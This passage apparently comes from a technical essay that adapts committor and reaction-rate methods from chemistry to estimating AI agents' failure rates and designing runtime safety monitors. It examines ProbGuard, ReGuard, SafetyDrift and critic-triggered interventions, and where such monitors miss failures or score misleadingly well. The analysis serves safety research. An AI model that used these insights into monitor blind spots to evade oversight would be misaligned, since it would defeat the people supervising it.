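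Their correction uses the system's long-run equilibrium and assumes that the process can run backwards as readily as forwards. Agents that permanently lose data don't meet those conditions. A simpler remedy for agents is to record, for each visit to a merged state in a finished run, whether the run went on to reach $B$ before $A$. The fraction of visits followed by $B$ before $A$ gives the average committor for those visits without any Markov assumption, but this method needs enough finished runs and doesn't measure how risk varies within the state.

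Merging different kinds of task can cause a larger error. Suppose half the runs that enter a risky state are sending emails. At each step they fail with probability 0.3 and return with probability 0.3, so their committor is 0.5. The other half are repairing a server. They fail with probability 0.01 and return with probability 0.09, so their committor is 0.1. A model that merges the two types gives 0.3, which is the right average for runs that have just entered the state. But most of the email runs leave within a few steps. Nearly all the runs still there after five steps are repairing servers, so the true average is about 0.11, while the merged model still gives 0.3.

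SafetyDrift's task categories differ even more. If a run that ends without a violation counts as a return, the committor is 1 at the start of a research and communication task and about 0.04 at the start of a system administration task. The 0.32 calculated above for the safe level matches neither value, and moving "critical" into $B$ changed it by only 0.10.

Repeated runs can reveal this kind of merging. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that if repeated runs share a hidden condition, such as task difficulty, they are at least as likely to all succeed as independent runs with the same average success rate, and the same holds for failures. In SafetyDrift's data, 52% of runs violated, so two independent runs would both violate about 27% of the time. Two runs from the same task category would both violate about 46% of the time. A gap this large is a good reason to fit a separate model for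 each category before debating where $B$ should begin.

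## How the definitions change an estimated failure rate

A committor gives the chance that an excursion will end in failure, but a company that runs an agent for years also needs to know how many excursions the agent will make.

The failure rate is therefore the rate at which runs leave $A$, multiplied by the average committor of the states they first enter. Chemists call this the Hill relation. In *Committor guided estimates of molecular transition rates*, Mitchell and Rotskoff (2024) simulate a molecule inside $A$, record how often it leaves and in which configurations, and average the committor over those configurations. The same method works for an agent if its log records the first state of every excursion.

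### Building the rate

Let $\pi(x)$ be the share of its steps that an agent spends in state $x$ over a very long time. The number of failures per step is

$$k = \sum_{x \in A}\,\sum_{y \notin A} \pi(x)\,P(x,y)\,q(y).$$

Each term is the frequency of one kind of move out of $A$, multiplied by the chance $q(y)$ that the run then fails before returning to $A$. If the move goes straight into $B$, $q(y)$ is 1.

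Suppose the backup agent leaves normal work for the deleting state with probability 0.01 per step. From there it has the usual probabilities of 0.6 for returning, 0.1 for loss and 0.3 for staying. After a loss, colleagues take 50 steps on average to repair the damage, and the agent then goes back to normal work. The agent spends 92.1% of its steps in $A$, so $k = 0.921 \times 0.01 \times 1/7$, or one failure every 760 steps.

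The formula is a special case of what chemists call the reactive current, the flow of runs on their way from $A$ to $B$. Helfmann and colleagues write the current from $x$ to $y$ as

$$f(x,y) = q^-(x)\,\pi(x)\,P(x,y)\,q(y),$$

where the backward committor $q^-(x)$ is the probability that a run now in $x$ was in $A$ more recently than in $B$. It is 1 in $A$, so adding up the current over all moves out of $A$ gives $k$. *Statistical Analysis of Tipping Pathways in Agent-Based Models* (2021) points out that counting the passages that start in $A$ gives the same rate as counting those that end in $B$. It also divides the share of time spent on such passages by $k$ to get their average length. For the backup agent this is 1.4 steps, which is very little time for anyone to intervene.

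One can also measure the rate between $A$ and $B$. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) gives it as the net current across any line that separates the two, with crossings towards $B$ counting as one and crossings back towards $A$ as minus one. Suppose a run goes from drafting to deleting, back to drafting, on to deleting again, and then loses data. It crosses the line between drafting and deleting twice forwards and once backwards, so it counts once.

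Small committors need the most careful estimates. Mitchell and Rotskoff found that their estimated rates were extremely sensitive to errors in the committor near the basins. An error of 0.007 hardly matters for a committor of 0.5, but if 1,000 excursions each start with a committor of 0.001, adding 0.007 to each raises the expected number of failures from one to eight. Mitchell and Rotskoff therefore fit the logarithm of the committor, which makes relative errors matter more than absolute errors.

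### Failures per what?

The rate for the backup agent looks very different in different units.

| Unit | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Excursion | 1 in 7 |
| Step | 1 in 760 |
| Step, leaving out repairs | 1 in 710 |
| Hour, at 30 seconds per step | 1 every 6.3 hours |
| Run of 50 steps that starts in $A$ | 6.6% of runs |

Leaving out repair time is the usual choice in chemistry. McCandler, Lorpaiboon and colleagues (2026), in *Markov State Models for Tracking Reaction Dynamics on Catalytic Nanoparticles*, divide the current by the share of time when the system had visited $A$ more recently than $B$. *Large enhancement of response times of a protein conformational switch* uses the same denominator. The resulting rate measures how readily a working agent fails. If repairs took 500 steps instead of 50, the rate per step would fall to 1 in 1,210, which would wrongly suggest that slower repairs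 made the agent safer. The rate that leaves out repair time would still be 1 in 710.

A failure rate per hour depends on how fast the agent works. A model that takes the same steps in half the time has the same failure rate per step but twice the rate per hour.

A rate per run depends on the length of the run and on whether excursions have time to finish. If the deleting state were ten times slower, with the same committor, the long-run rate would be one failure every 850 steps. A 50-step run would have a failure rate of 4.6%, lower than the 5.9% calculated from the long-run rate, because some excursions would still be unfinished at the end. Helfmann and colleagues likewise found much lower average rates when they restricted transitions to a short time window. "Failures per run" can also mean either the average number of failures in a run or the share of runs that fail. If 100 runs contain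 ten failures, all in four runs, the average is 0.1 failures per run, but only 4% of runs fail.

*SCARCE* (2026) considers the probability of a safety violation per turn of conversation for a chatbot with many users, a given fraction of whom are trying to cause one. A change in the users can raise this rate even if the model stays the same.

### When failure ends the run

Suppose every failure ends the run, and the company then resets the whole system. In one year, the agent starts drafting a list of files 1,000 times, goes on to delete files 200 times, and loses data 10 times. If $A$ contains only normal work, there are 1,000 excursions with a 1% risk each, and if $A$ also includes drafting, there are 200 excursions with a 5% risk each, so the total is 10 failures under either definition.

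The total number of losses doesn't depend on where $A$ is. Moving $A$ doesn't make the estimate more precise either, because if failures are independent, a count of ten has a standard error of about three whether it comes from 1,000 excursions or 200. But the risk per excursion is five times as high with 200 excursions, so a company should compare that figure between two agents only if both use the same $A$.

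This argument assumes that a reset erases everything relevant. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study what happens when it doesn't. They consider a dangerous task with several milestones, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure, and count completing the task as the event to avoid. If each milestone has a small success probability $p$, the chance of completing all $m$ of them within $n$ attempts is roughly

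$$n\,p^m \quad\text{if every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start,}$$

$$\frac{(np)^m}{m!} \quad\text{if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.}$$

An attempt here is one try at one milestone, not a run through the whole task. Suppose an evaluator tests each of four milestones ten times and the agent fails every time. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the evaluator can be 97.5% confident that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same test results support that bound for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the tests, which the tests can't check.

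An agent that returns to $A$ with a half-written deletion script may be more likely to fail on its next excursion. A long-run average over excursions that start with and without such a script can still give the correct overall failure rate, but only if their proportions stay the same in the future.

### When a second failure is new

If the agent continues after a failure, $A$ can change the number of failures. Suppose a log contains the states

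$$S,\ M,\ F,\ M,\ F,\ M,\ S,\ F.$$

In $S$ the agent is doing normal work. In $M$ it is working through its deletion list, but no last copy is missing. In $F$, the failure set, a last copy is missing.

If only $S$ is safe, there are two failures. The agent fails at the third step and doesn't return to $S$ until the seventh, so the loss at the fifth step is part of the same failure. The last step is a new failure. If $S$ and $M$ are both safe, the agent returns to safety between losses, so there are three failures.

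The choice of denominator can reverse which definition gives the higher rate. Per step, the rate is 2/8 with only $S$ safe and 3/8 with both safe, so the larger safe basin looks worse. The other denominator counts only the steps for which the agent was in $A$ more recently than in $B$. There are three such steps with only $S$ safe and five with both safe, so the rates become 2/3 and 3/5, and the larger basin looks better.

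Over a long log, the gap between the two counts depends on how risky $M$ is. Suppose every repair puts the agent back in $M$, and let $q_M$ be the committor there when only $S$ is safe. Each episode then contains an average of

$$\frac{1}{1-q_M}$$

losses. If $q_M$ is 1/7, this is about 1.2, so the definitions nearly agree. If it is 0.5, the larger basin gives twice as many failures.

A company that wants to know how many files it will lose should count all three losses. If it wants to know how often it will need to investigate an agent, counting two may be more useful, because the second loss could come from the same bad list as the first.

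### Flickering over a boundary

A run can also produce many failures by hovering near a boundary, which chemists call recrossing. Suppose a program gives each state a risk score, and $A$ contains every state that scores below 0.5 and $B$ contains the rest. A run with scores of 0.48, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.53 fails three times, although its risk hardly changes.

Recrossing at the edge of $A$ is less of a problem if $B$ is far away. It adds many short excursions, but these have very small committors, so the total number of failures stays about the same. However, the extra excursions make the risk per excursion almost meaningless.

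Imperfect checks can cause recrossing even when nothing in the environment changes. Suppose the last copy is missing for 500 steps, and a program that checks the storage has an independent 1% chance at each step of wrongly reporting it present. If a single false report counts as a return, the log will contain about five false returns. Each is followed by a false new failure, so the log will show about six failures for one loss.

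A gap between $A$ and $B$ prevents most of this. If $A$ contains scores below 0.3 and $B$ contains scores above 0.7, the run above never enters either set. *Large enhancement of response times of a protein conformational switch* leaves a wide gap by putting each state's boundary where the probability peaks, so a protein counts as having entered a state only after it reaches a configuration typical of that state.

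Separate entry and exit criteria work in a similar way. The backup agent might have to complete ten clean steps to enter $A$, but leave it only when it obtains a password that allows deletion. An agent with five clean steps and no password could be inside or outside $A$, depending on what it did earlier, so the state has to record whether the agent is in $A$.

Averaging a risk score over time smooths out brief fluctuations, but it can also hide real failures. If an agent leaks a password at one step, scoring 1 there and 0 at the next four, its average over the five steps is only 0.2. Averaging suits noisy measurements of a lasting condition, but a permanent flag is safer for an event such as a leak.

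### A chemical system where the boundaries hardly mattered

McCandler and colleagues used both a gap and averaging in their simulations of hydrogen on rhodium, a metal catalyst, to find how quickly hydrogen molecules split into atoms and how quickly the atoms rejoin. They counted an atom as bonded if its nearest hydrogen neighbour was less than 1.0 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) away, as separate if it was more than 1.5 ångström away, and as intermediate otherwise. They averaged the distances over 50 femtoseconds, about five frames of the simulation, so that a single vibration could not easily move an atom from one set to the other.

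Some atoms didn't fit this scheme, because a hydrogen atom directly on top of a rhodium atom could have two close hydrogen neighbours without being part of a molecule. McCandler and colleagues classed any atom with several neighbours within 1.5 ångström as intermediate, along with those neighbours.

They report that the rates depended only slightly on the definitions of $A$ and $B$, as expected for metastable states. In one test system, the joining and splitting reaction had a timescale of about 59 picoseconds, more than a thousand times the averaging window.

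Agents may not have such a clear separation. The line of eight positions from the last section shows how much the separation matters. A run moves left or right with probability one third each and otherwise stays where it is, and it spends an equal share of time at every position. If the move between positions 4 and 5 instead has a probability of only 0.001 in each direction, the two halves of the line become long-lived states.

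| $A$ | $B$ | Ordinary line | Line with a rare middle step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 7–8 | one passage per 120 steps | one passage per 8,096 steps |
| 1–3 | 6–8 | one passage per 72 steps | one passage per 8,048 steps |
| 1–4 | 5–8 | one passage per 24 steps | one passage per 8,000 steps |

Moving the boundaries of the safe basin and the failure set multiplies the estimated failure rate by five on the ordinary line, but changes it by about 1% on the line with the rare step. Most passages on the ordinary line are random wandering. On the other line, almost all the time before a failure is spent waiting for the same rare step, wherever the boundaries are.

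Deleting the last copy of some data may be a rare and distinct event, but an agent that moves back and forth between reading files, editing them and asking for permissions may have no rare step between the safe basin and the failure set. A gap between the two sets stops a run from switching rapidly between them, though the estimated failure rate will still depend on how wide the gap is.

### Sampling rare failures

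If one run in 100,000 fails, 5,000 ordinary runs will contain no failures about 95% of the time. Importance splitting uses the same simulation effort more efficiently by setting intermediate levels between the start and the failure. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) describes two versions. Fixed Effort starts each new round of simulations from runs that reached the next level, while RESTART splits promising runs and merges the copies if they fall back below a level.

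Suppose there are five levels, the last being failure, and a run has a 0.1 chance of reaching the first level and the same chance of moving from each level to the next. Multiplying the five chances gives a failure probability of $10^{-5}$. With 1,000 runs per level, the relative standard error of the estimate is about 21%, as long as all runs that reach a level have the same chance of continuing.

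Such methods need both $A$ and $B$ to calculate a rate for a molecule. For example, *Unsupervised Learning of Progress Coordinates during Weighted Ensemble Simulations* calculates how fast a protein folds from the steady flow of trajectories that start in the unfolded state and reach the folded one. Many related methods also use $A$ to determine when to stop a simulation that has turned back.

Recent methods for language models don't use a return set. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many responses to one prompt and give each an equal weight. At intervals, they group the unfinished responses by signs of how each will end. They copy responses in groups that have few, drop some from groups that have many, and adjust the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is the total weight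 of the finished responses that count as the event. Poorly chosen groups make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

Each response has a fixed length, so it needs no other stopping condition. At the end, it either meets the definition of the event or doesn't.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, using a classifier to find toxic ones. For one prompt, the most accurate version of the method gave an average estimate of $1.25 \times 10^{-5}$ over 40 repeats, against a reference value of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$. The close match is partly luck, because the reference has a standard error of about 28%: it comes from about a million ordinary samples, of which only about 13 were toxic. Separate repeats also varied by more than the probability itself.

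For another prompt, widening the definition of toxic by lowering the classifier's threshold from 5 to 3 raised the reference probability more than sixfold, from $4.39 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.89 \times 10^{-4}$. The weighted samples could be reused, and the versions guided by the model's internal representations gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference. Two methods that had targeted the original event gave estimates about 60% too low because they had rarely sampled stories that are toxic only under the wider definition.

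*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal guide for this kind of search as the probability that the event will eventually occur, given the text so far. This probability obeys the same averaging equation as the committor, but its values are fixed only at the end of the text, where it is 1 if the event has occurred and 0 if it hasn't. It is therefore a fixed-length form of the eventual failure probability $F$.

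Calculating this guide would require summing over every continuation, so Yang and colleagues instead alter the model's weights to make the event more common, then correct for the change when estimating its probability. In their most verifiable tests, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. But with 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. They were motivated by the danger of an agent deleting a production database, but the largest model they tested has about 2.6 billion parameters.

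The same methods could estimate the chance that an agent fails at any point in a 50-step job, again without a safe basin. An agent in a continuing role has no last step, so a simulation needs another stopping point. In the backup example, a simulation that starts in the deleting state takes 1.4 steps on average to reach $A$ or $B$. If it continues until the agent fails, it takes 610 steps on average. Stopping at $A$ saves almost all of those steps, but the resulting probability has to be multiplied by how often the agent leaves $A$ to give a failure rate.

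Splitting an agent's run is also harder than splitting a text. Each copy of the run needs its own files, credentials and outside systems, or a deletion in one run will affect the others. Simulations that stop when the last copy of some data is deleted can't be reused if someone later narrows $B$ to permanent losses.

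## What a monitor flags under each definition

A company can interrupt a run before it fails by using a monitor that raises an alarm when the estimated committor value reaches a threshold. Redefining $A$ or $B$ changes which runs the monitor flags and how early it flags them, even if the threshold stays the same.

### Threshold and lead time

Let $X_t$ be the state of the run after $t$ steps and $\theta$ the threshold. A monitor that reads the committor raises its alarm at step

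$$\tau = \min\{t : q(X_t) \ge \theta\}.$$

If the run enters $B$ at step $T_B$, the lead time is $T_B - \tau$ steps. An alarm at the moment of failure has zero lead time and leaves no chance to act, so it should count as a miss.

If the committor is correct and nobody acts on the alarms, at least a share $\theta$ of the runs that the monitor flags in the intermediate region will reach $B$ before $A$. But the monitor may catch few of the failures. In the backup example, every data loss comes directly from the deleting state, where the committor is 0.14. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would miss every loss, even though its estimates are correct.

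The right threshold depends on what failures and interruptions cost. Suppose a colleague's check costs £20 and always prevents the failure, and a permanent loss costs £10,000. The check is worthwhile when the committor for permanent loss is above 0.002. If $B$ instead contains every deletion of a last copy, most failures end in a restore, which might cost £10. The average failure then costs about £2,100, so the threshold should rise to about 0.0095. A team that widens $B$ and keeps its old threshold will interrupt too many runs.

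### SafetyDrift at three thresholds

The earlier calculation gave SafetyDrift's chain an invented 0.12 chance of ending safely before each move. The table lists the levels a monitor would flag before the run enters $B$.

| Threshold | $B$ = violated | $B$ = critical or violated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | mild, elevated |
| 0.4 | mild | safe, mild, elevated |
| 0.3 | safe, mild, elevated, critical | safe, mild, elevated |

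At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor gives no warning under the narrow definition, although 32% of runs that start at the safe level end in a violation. Under the wide definition, it flags the mild and elevated levels. At a threshold of 0.4, the monitor flags the first step of every run under the wide definition.

These results also depend on the 0.12 chance of ending safely. If it were 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 would flag the mild and elevated levels under both definitions. If it were 0.25, that threshold would flag neither level under either definition.

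Lead time also changes with $B$. If the monitor raises an alarm when a run enters the elevated level, the alarm comes an average of 5.5 steps before the violation in runs that go on to violate. With the wider failure set, the average lead time is 3.5 steps, because some runs stop at "critical" on the way. The 3.7-step lead time that Dhodapkar and Pishori report for their monitor therefore can't be compared with that of a monitor that uses a different $B$.

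### No alarms inside the safe basin

The committor is 0 everywhere in $A$ by definition, so a monitor that uses it with any threshold above 0 never flags a state in $A$. If an agent goes straight from $A$ to $B$, the monitor gives no warning of that failure.

Using $q$ is reasonable if the remaining risk inside $A$ is small, because $q$ is then close to the eventual failure probability $F$. It also suits decisions about a single episode, such as whether to interrupt an agent that has started deleting files. $F$ is better for deciding whether to let an agent start a job with a definite end, because it includes the risk from every later episode.

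For an agent that works indefinitely, $F$ may be close to 1 in every state, and a monitor that uses it would raise alarms constantly. A short enough fixed horizon avoids this. In the backup example, the probability of a loss within the next 50 steps is about 7% from normal work and 20% from the deleting state, so a threshold of 10% separates them. With a horizon of 200 steps, the probability from normal work is about 24%, so the same threshold flags normal work too. A sensible horizon is the time until someone next checks on the agent.

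### ProbGuard in the household

ProbGuard is a monitor that uses $F$. Wang, Wei and two colleagues first released it in August 2025 under the name Pro2Guard. An expert writes predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the agent and its surroundings. Each combination of true and false values is a state, and the expert marks some states as unsafe. The program then counts how often each state follows another in recorded runs, adds one to the count of every transition the expert considers possible, and converts the counts into probabilities. During a run, a model checker calculates the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from the current one, and the monitor intervenes if that probability is too high.

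One of their examples is a rule that a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. These predicates don't record how long the agent has been away, so an agent that has been gone for nine minutes gets the same estimate as one that has just left.

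Wang and Wei tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They fitted a chain for each task from 30 runs. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt. Their current paper gives each threshold as a minimum probability of staying safe. The table gives it as a maximum probability of failure, so their 0.9 appears as 0.1.

| Threshold | Response | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
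|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | 0% |
| 0.7 | Stop | 29.17% | 48.96% | 22% |
| 0.5 | Stop | 21.35% | 41.14% | 38% |
| 0.3 | Stop | 5.20% | 20.31% | 74% |
| 0.1 | Stop | 2.60% | 10.42% | 87% |
| 0.1 | Warn | 14.07% | 47.74% | 38% |

The last column is the percentage left after subtracting unsafe and completed runs, assuming no run was both, as the figures without a monitor suggest. At a threshold of 0.1, stopping cuts unsafe runs from 40.63% to 2.60%, but completed tasks fall from 59.38% to 10.42%.

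Much of this reduction comes from stopping so many runs. A program that stopped 87% of runs at random would leave about 5.3% unsafe and 7.7% complete. ProbGuard leaves half as many unsafe runs and a third more completed ones. At a threshold of 0.7 it is close to chance, since stopping 22% of runs at random would leave about 32% unsafe and 46% complete.

At the same threshold, warnings preserve far more completed tasks than stopping does, but they leave more than five times as many unsafe runs. It is also unclear whether all the stopped runs ended safely, since an agent that halts while the stove is on has not returned to safe operation.

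The thresholds are only rough probabilities. By Wang and Wei's analysis, estimating the probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes at least 185 runs, and the smoothing they used for household tasks raises the minimum to 530.

### A fork in the microwave

In an example from the 2025 version of the paper, the danger is that an agent runs a microwave with a fork inside. The probability of eventual failure is 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork is in the microwave.

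Suppose that returning to the starting state counts as safe. Let $h$ be the probability that a run with the fork inside returns to the start before it fails. Then

$$0.34 = q + 0.04\,h.$$

If no run returns to the start, $h$ is 0 and $q$ is 0.34. If every run returns to the start unless it fails first, $h = 1-q$ and $q = 0.30/0.96 = 0.3125$. The committor must lie between these two values, and adding this safe basin changes the monitor's reading by less than 0.03.

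Moving "fork inside" into $B$ has a much larger effect. The committor there becomes 1, so every threshold flags it, but the alarm has no lead time. The eventual failure probability at the start also rises. If the agent can reach the danger only by putting the fork inside, the chance that it ever puts the fork inside is $0.04/0.34$, or about 0.12. With a threshold of 0.1, a monitor that uses $F$ would now raise an alarm before the agent touches the fork.

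### Long warnings on the road

Wang and Wei also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and doesn't use a language model. In each of seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, the monitor raised an alarm beforehand at all three thresholds. They then ran it on safe drives from six other scenarios to measure false alarms.

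| Threshold | Safe drives flagged | Lead time, left turn | Lead time, other collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0% | 0.34 s | 12.57 s |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.76 s | 23.02 s |
| 0.3 | 100% | 23.87 s | 38.66 s |

The threshold that gives the longest warnings also flags every safe drive. For the left turn, the 2025 version lists estimated collision risks of 41.58%, 47.15% and 56.78% for three states that don't end the run. All three are above 0.3, so a monitor with that threshold raises an alarm in each. An alarm that is always on also detects every collision, so full detection at 0.3 doesn't show that the monitor can tell dangerous driving from safe driving. Its lead time may be just the time from the start of the scenario to the crash.

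A scenario in which the car fails to stop for a yellow light is better evidence, because the alarm came 15.84 seconds before the violation even at 0.7, where the monitor flagged no safe drives. But in one red-light scenario, the alarm came 0.01 seconds before the violation at both 0.7 and 0.5. Each check takes about 0.1 seconds, so the car would have broken the law before the monitor finished its calculation.

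### Scores that flatter a monitor

An evaluation can overstate a monitor's performance when the same rules produce both the monitor's alarms and the labels used to score them. In SafetyDrift, the rules that place a run at "mild" or "critical" also determine whether it has reached "violated". If the rules misclassify a situation, the alarms and labels will both be wrong in the same way, and the score won't reflect the error.

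Suppose ten (an invented number) of the 38 runs labeled as violations in SafetyDrift's test set were harmless emails from which the agent had removed all private data, and the monitor flagged all ten. With correct labels, the monitor would have caught 26 of 28 violations, which is still 93%. But it would have flagged 14 of 44 safe runs, or 32%, instead of 4 of 34, or 12%. To find out how many of the labeled violations were harmless, someone would have to read the emails, or have a separate judge read them, without seeing the monitor's risk levels.

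A monitor can also score well by recognising hard tasks. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose half the tasks fail 90% of the time and half fail 10% of the time, and a monitor gives every run of a hard task the same high score and every run of an easy task the same low one. Its AUROC is 0.90 across all runs but 0.5 among runs of the same task, because its scores don't depend on how a particular run is going.

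*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how much of a monitor's score remains when the comparison is limited to runs of the same model on the same task. For coding agents, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends reporting this restricted score alongside the usual AUROC. It also suggests comparing the monitor with predictors that use only problem difficulty, model ability or run length. High scores between tasks can help a company choose which jobs to supervise, but they don't show that the monitor can pick the right moment to interrupt a job.

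### Interventions change the process

A committor estimated from unmonitored runs describes what happens when nobody intervenes. Once a monitor acts on its alarms, the agent follows different transition probabilities, and the old committor no longer predicts how its runs end.

In the backup example, suppose a monitor with a threshold of 0.1 warns the agent whenever it enters the deleting state. The warning lowers the probability of loss per step from 0.1 to 0.02 and raises the probability of a return from 0.6 to 0.68, so the committor falls from 0.14 to $0.02/0.7$, or about 0.03. Of every hundred runs that get a warning, 97 now return safely. Anyone who scores the alarms against these outcomes will count 97 false alarms, even though the warnings prevented about eleven losses.

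If the company then fits a new chain to the logs of its monitored runs, the chain puts the risk from the deleting state at 0.03. This is below the threshold, so the monitor stops sending warnings and the risk goes back to 0.14. To avoid this, the state should include whether the agent has received a warning, so that the chain keeps separate probabilities for runs with and without one. The company also needs some runs in which the monitor records its alarms but doesn't act on them. For dangerous jobs, it can collect these runs in a simulated environment.

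### Accurate predictions that make agents worse

Interventions can also do harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict from an unfinished run whether the agent would fail at its task. This critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks that were not in its training data. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

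Three agents then attempted tasks from three benchmarks: HotPotQA, whose questions require several pieces of evidence; GAIA, whose tasks require web searches and other tools; and ALFWorld, which simulates household chores. The table compares the success rate without the critic to the best rate among four versions of the intervention.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
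| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

No version improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 and 30 percentage points even with the least harmful one. The only statistically clear gain was 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, where it failed more than 90% of the time without help.

Vasudev and colleagues explain this by separating runs that the intervention rescues from runs that it spoils. Let $p$ be the failure rate without interventions, $r$ the share of failing runs that the interventions turn into successes, and $d$ the share of successful runs that they turn into failures. The success rate changes by

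$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, so the interventions would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and the pilot correctly predicted an improvement.

Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, all six thresholds tested, from 0.4 to 0.9, gave a lower success rate than no intervention. The success rate was 57% without interventions, 51% with the critic, and 49% when actions were undone at random as often as the critic undid them. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer and then abandoned it. Even a perfect predictor, which intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, would have raised success on HotPotQA by just 4 to 8 percentage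 points.

The critic's AUROC may partly reflect task difficulty, since its 1,372 test samples came from only 21 tasks, but task difficulty can't explain the low ceiling for a perfect predictor. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* similarly recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts. Otherwise, a retry may look useful only because it gives the agent another attempt.

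These were failures at a task, and the trade-off changes when a failure does serious harm. If a failure is 100 times as bad as spoiling a successful run, and the spoiled runs do no harm of their own, then at the pilot's values of $r$ and $d$, interventions are worthwhile once more than about 4.5% of runs fail. Even a monitor that spoils many successful runs may therefore be worth having when failures are rare but disastrous.

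Vasudev and colleagues also suggest running the agent several times and choosing the best result. On HotPotQA, always choosing the better of two runs would have gained 7 to 11 points. This works for answering questions, but it wouldn't help the backup agent if one of the runs had already deleted the last copy of a live database.

### Pairing the alarm with a recovery policy

A monitor that only stops the agent assumes that stopping is safe. *From Refusal to Recovery* drops this assumption and trains a guardrail, ReGuard, that both detects danger and chooses what to do about it. Its failure set consists of outcomes, such as a car hitting an obstacle or a shopping basket exceeding its budget, so the wording of the agent's output doesn't affect what counts as a failure.

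The method gives each state $s$ a margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. For a shopping agent with a $50 budget, the margin is $50 minus the total in the basket. The value of a state is then

$$V = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\,\ell(s_t),$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. This is the smallest margin the run will ever have if the best possible policy takes over now. If it is negative, no policy can avoid failure. ReGuard estimates this value for each action that the agent proposes. If it is positive, the agent goes ahead, and otherwise ReGuard substitutes an action of its own.

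A committor instead describes what this particular agent will probably do. An agent that is about to delete the last copy of a database may have a committor of 0.9, but blocking its next command would prevent the loss, so $V$ is positive. A fast car one metre from a wall has a negative $V$ whoever is driving, because no driver could stop it in time. An alarm based on the committor should come before $V$ turns negative, because after that no intervention will work.

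In a simulated driving task, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it did all the steering. A version with direct access to the car's true position did so in 85.2%, and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, did so in 39.5%. The shopping task had only eight baskets, which is too few to show much. ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept seven within budget, while the untrained Llama models kept four or five.

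The same experiments show how a monitor that can only stop an agent can get a misleadingly good score. A guardrail modelled on Meta's LlamaGuard, which refuses unsafe actions, had the lowest failure rate when it supervised other driving agents. But the simulation ended as soon as the guardrail refused an action, before the car could crash, and the cars reached their goal no more often than they did without the guardrail. If $A$ includes the moments just before a crash as safe endings, the low failure rate results from that choice of $A$.

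Adding a recovery policy to this guardrail hardly helped, even when the policy reached the goal in 82% of runs on its own. The guardrail had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often raised the alarm when the car could no longer avoid one. ReGuard trains the monitor and the recovery policy together, so it can intervene while its policy can still help.

ReGuard still overestimates its ability to recover. In the driving task, it flagged only 56% of the proposed actions that would have led to a failure its recovery policy could not prevent. It also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which few agent environments have. Finally, it is trained to avoid one fixed failure set, so a team that changes $B$ has to train a new guardrail. With a fitted chain, the team would only have to solve the equations again.

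## Testing a definition and reporting it

A team can test its choice of $A$ and $B$ before it relies on any committor, failure rate or alarm. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write both sets as rules before looking at how any run ended.
2. Have several people apply the rules to the same records independently, and examine their disagreements.
3. Save states near each boundary, restart many runs from each, and estimate $q$ with an interval.
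4. Start runs inside $A$ and count how many fail.
5. Check whether states with the same label but different histories lead to different outcomes.
6. Recalculate the results under other reasonable definitions.

### Rules and labels

A rule is decidable if anyone with the full record of a state can tell whether the state is in the set. "The agent has lost important data" fails this test because people disagree about what is important. "The storage system holds no readable backup of this database" passes. Writing the rules first stops the team from picking the boundary that makes its agent look best.

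Even careful rules don't settle every case. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, collected 700 risky moments from phone apps and specified the safe and unsafe actions for each. They could not score 16 of the moments automatically, and in another 32 the screen areas for the safe and unsafe taps overlapped.

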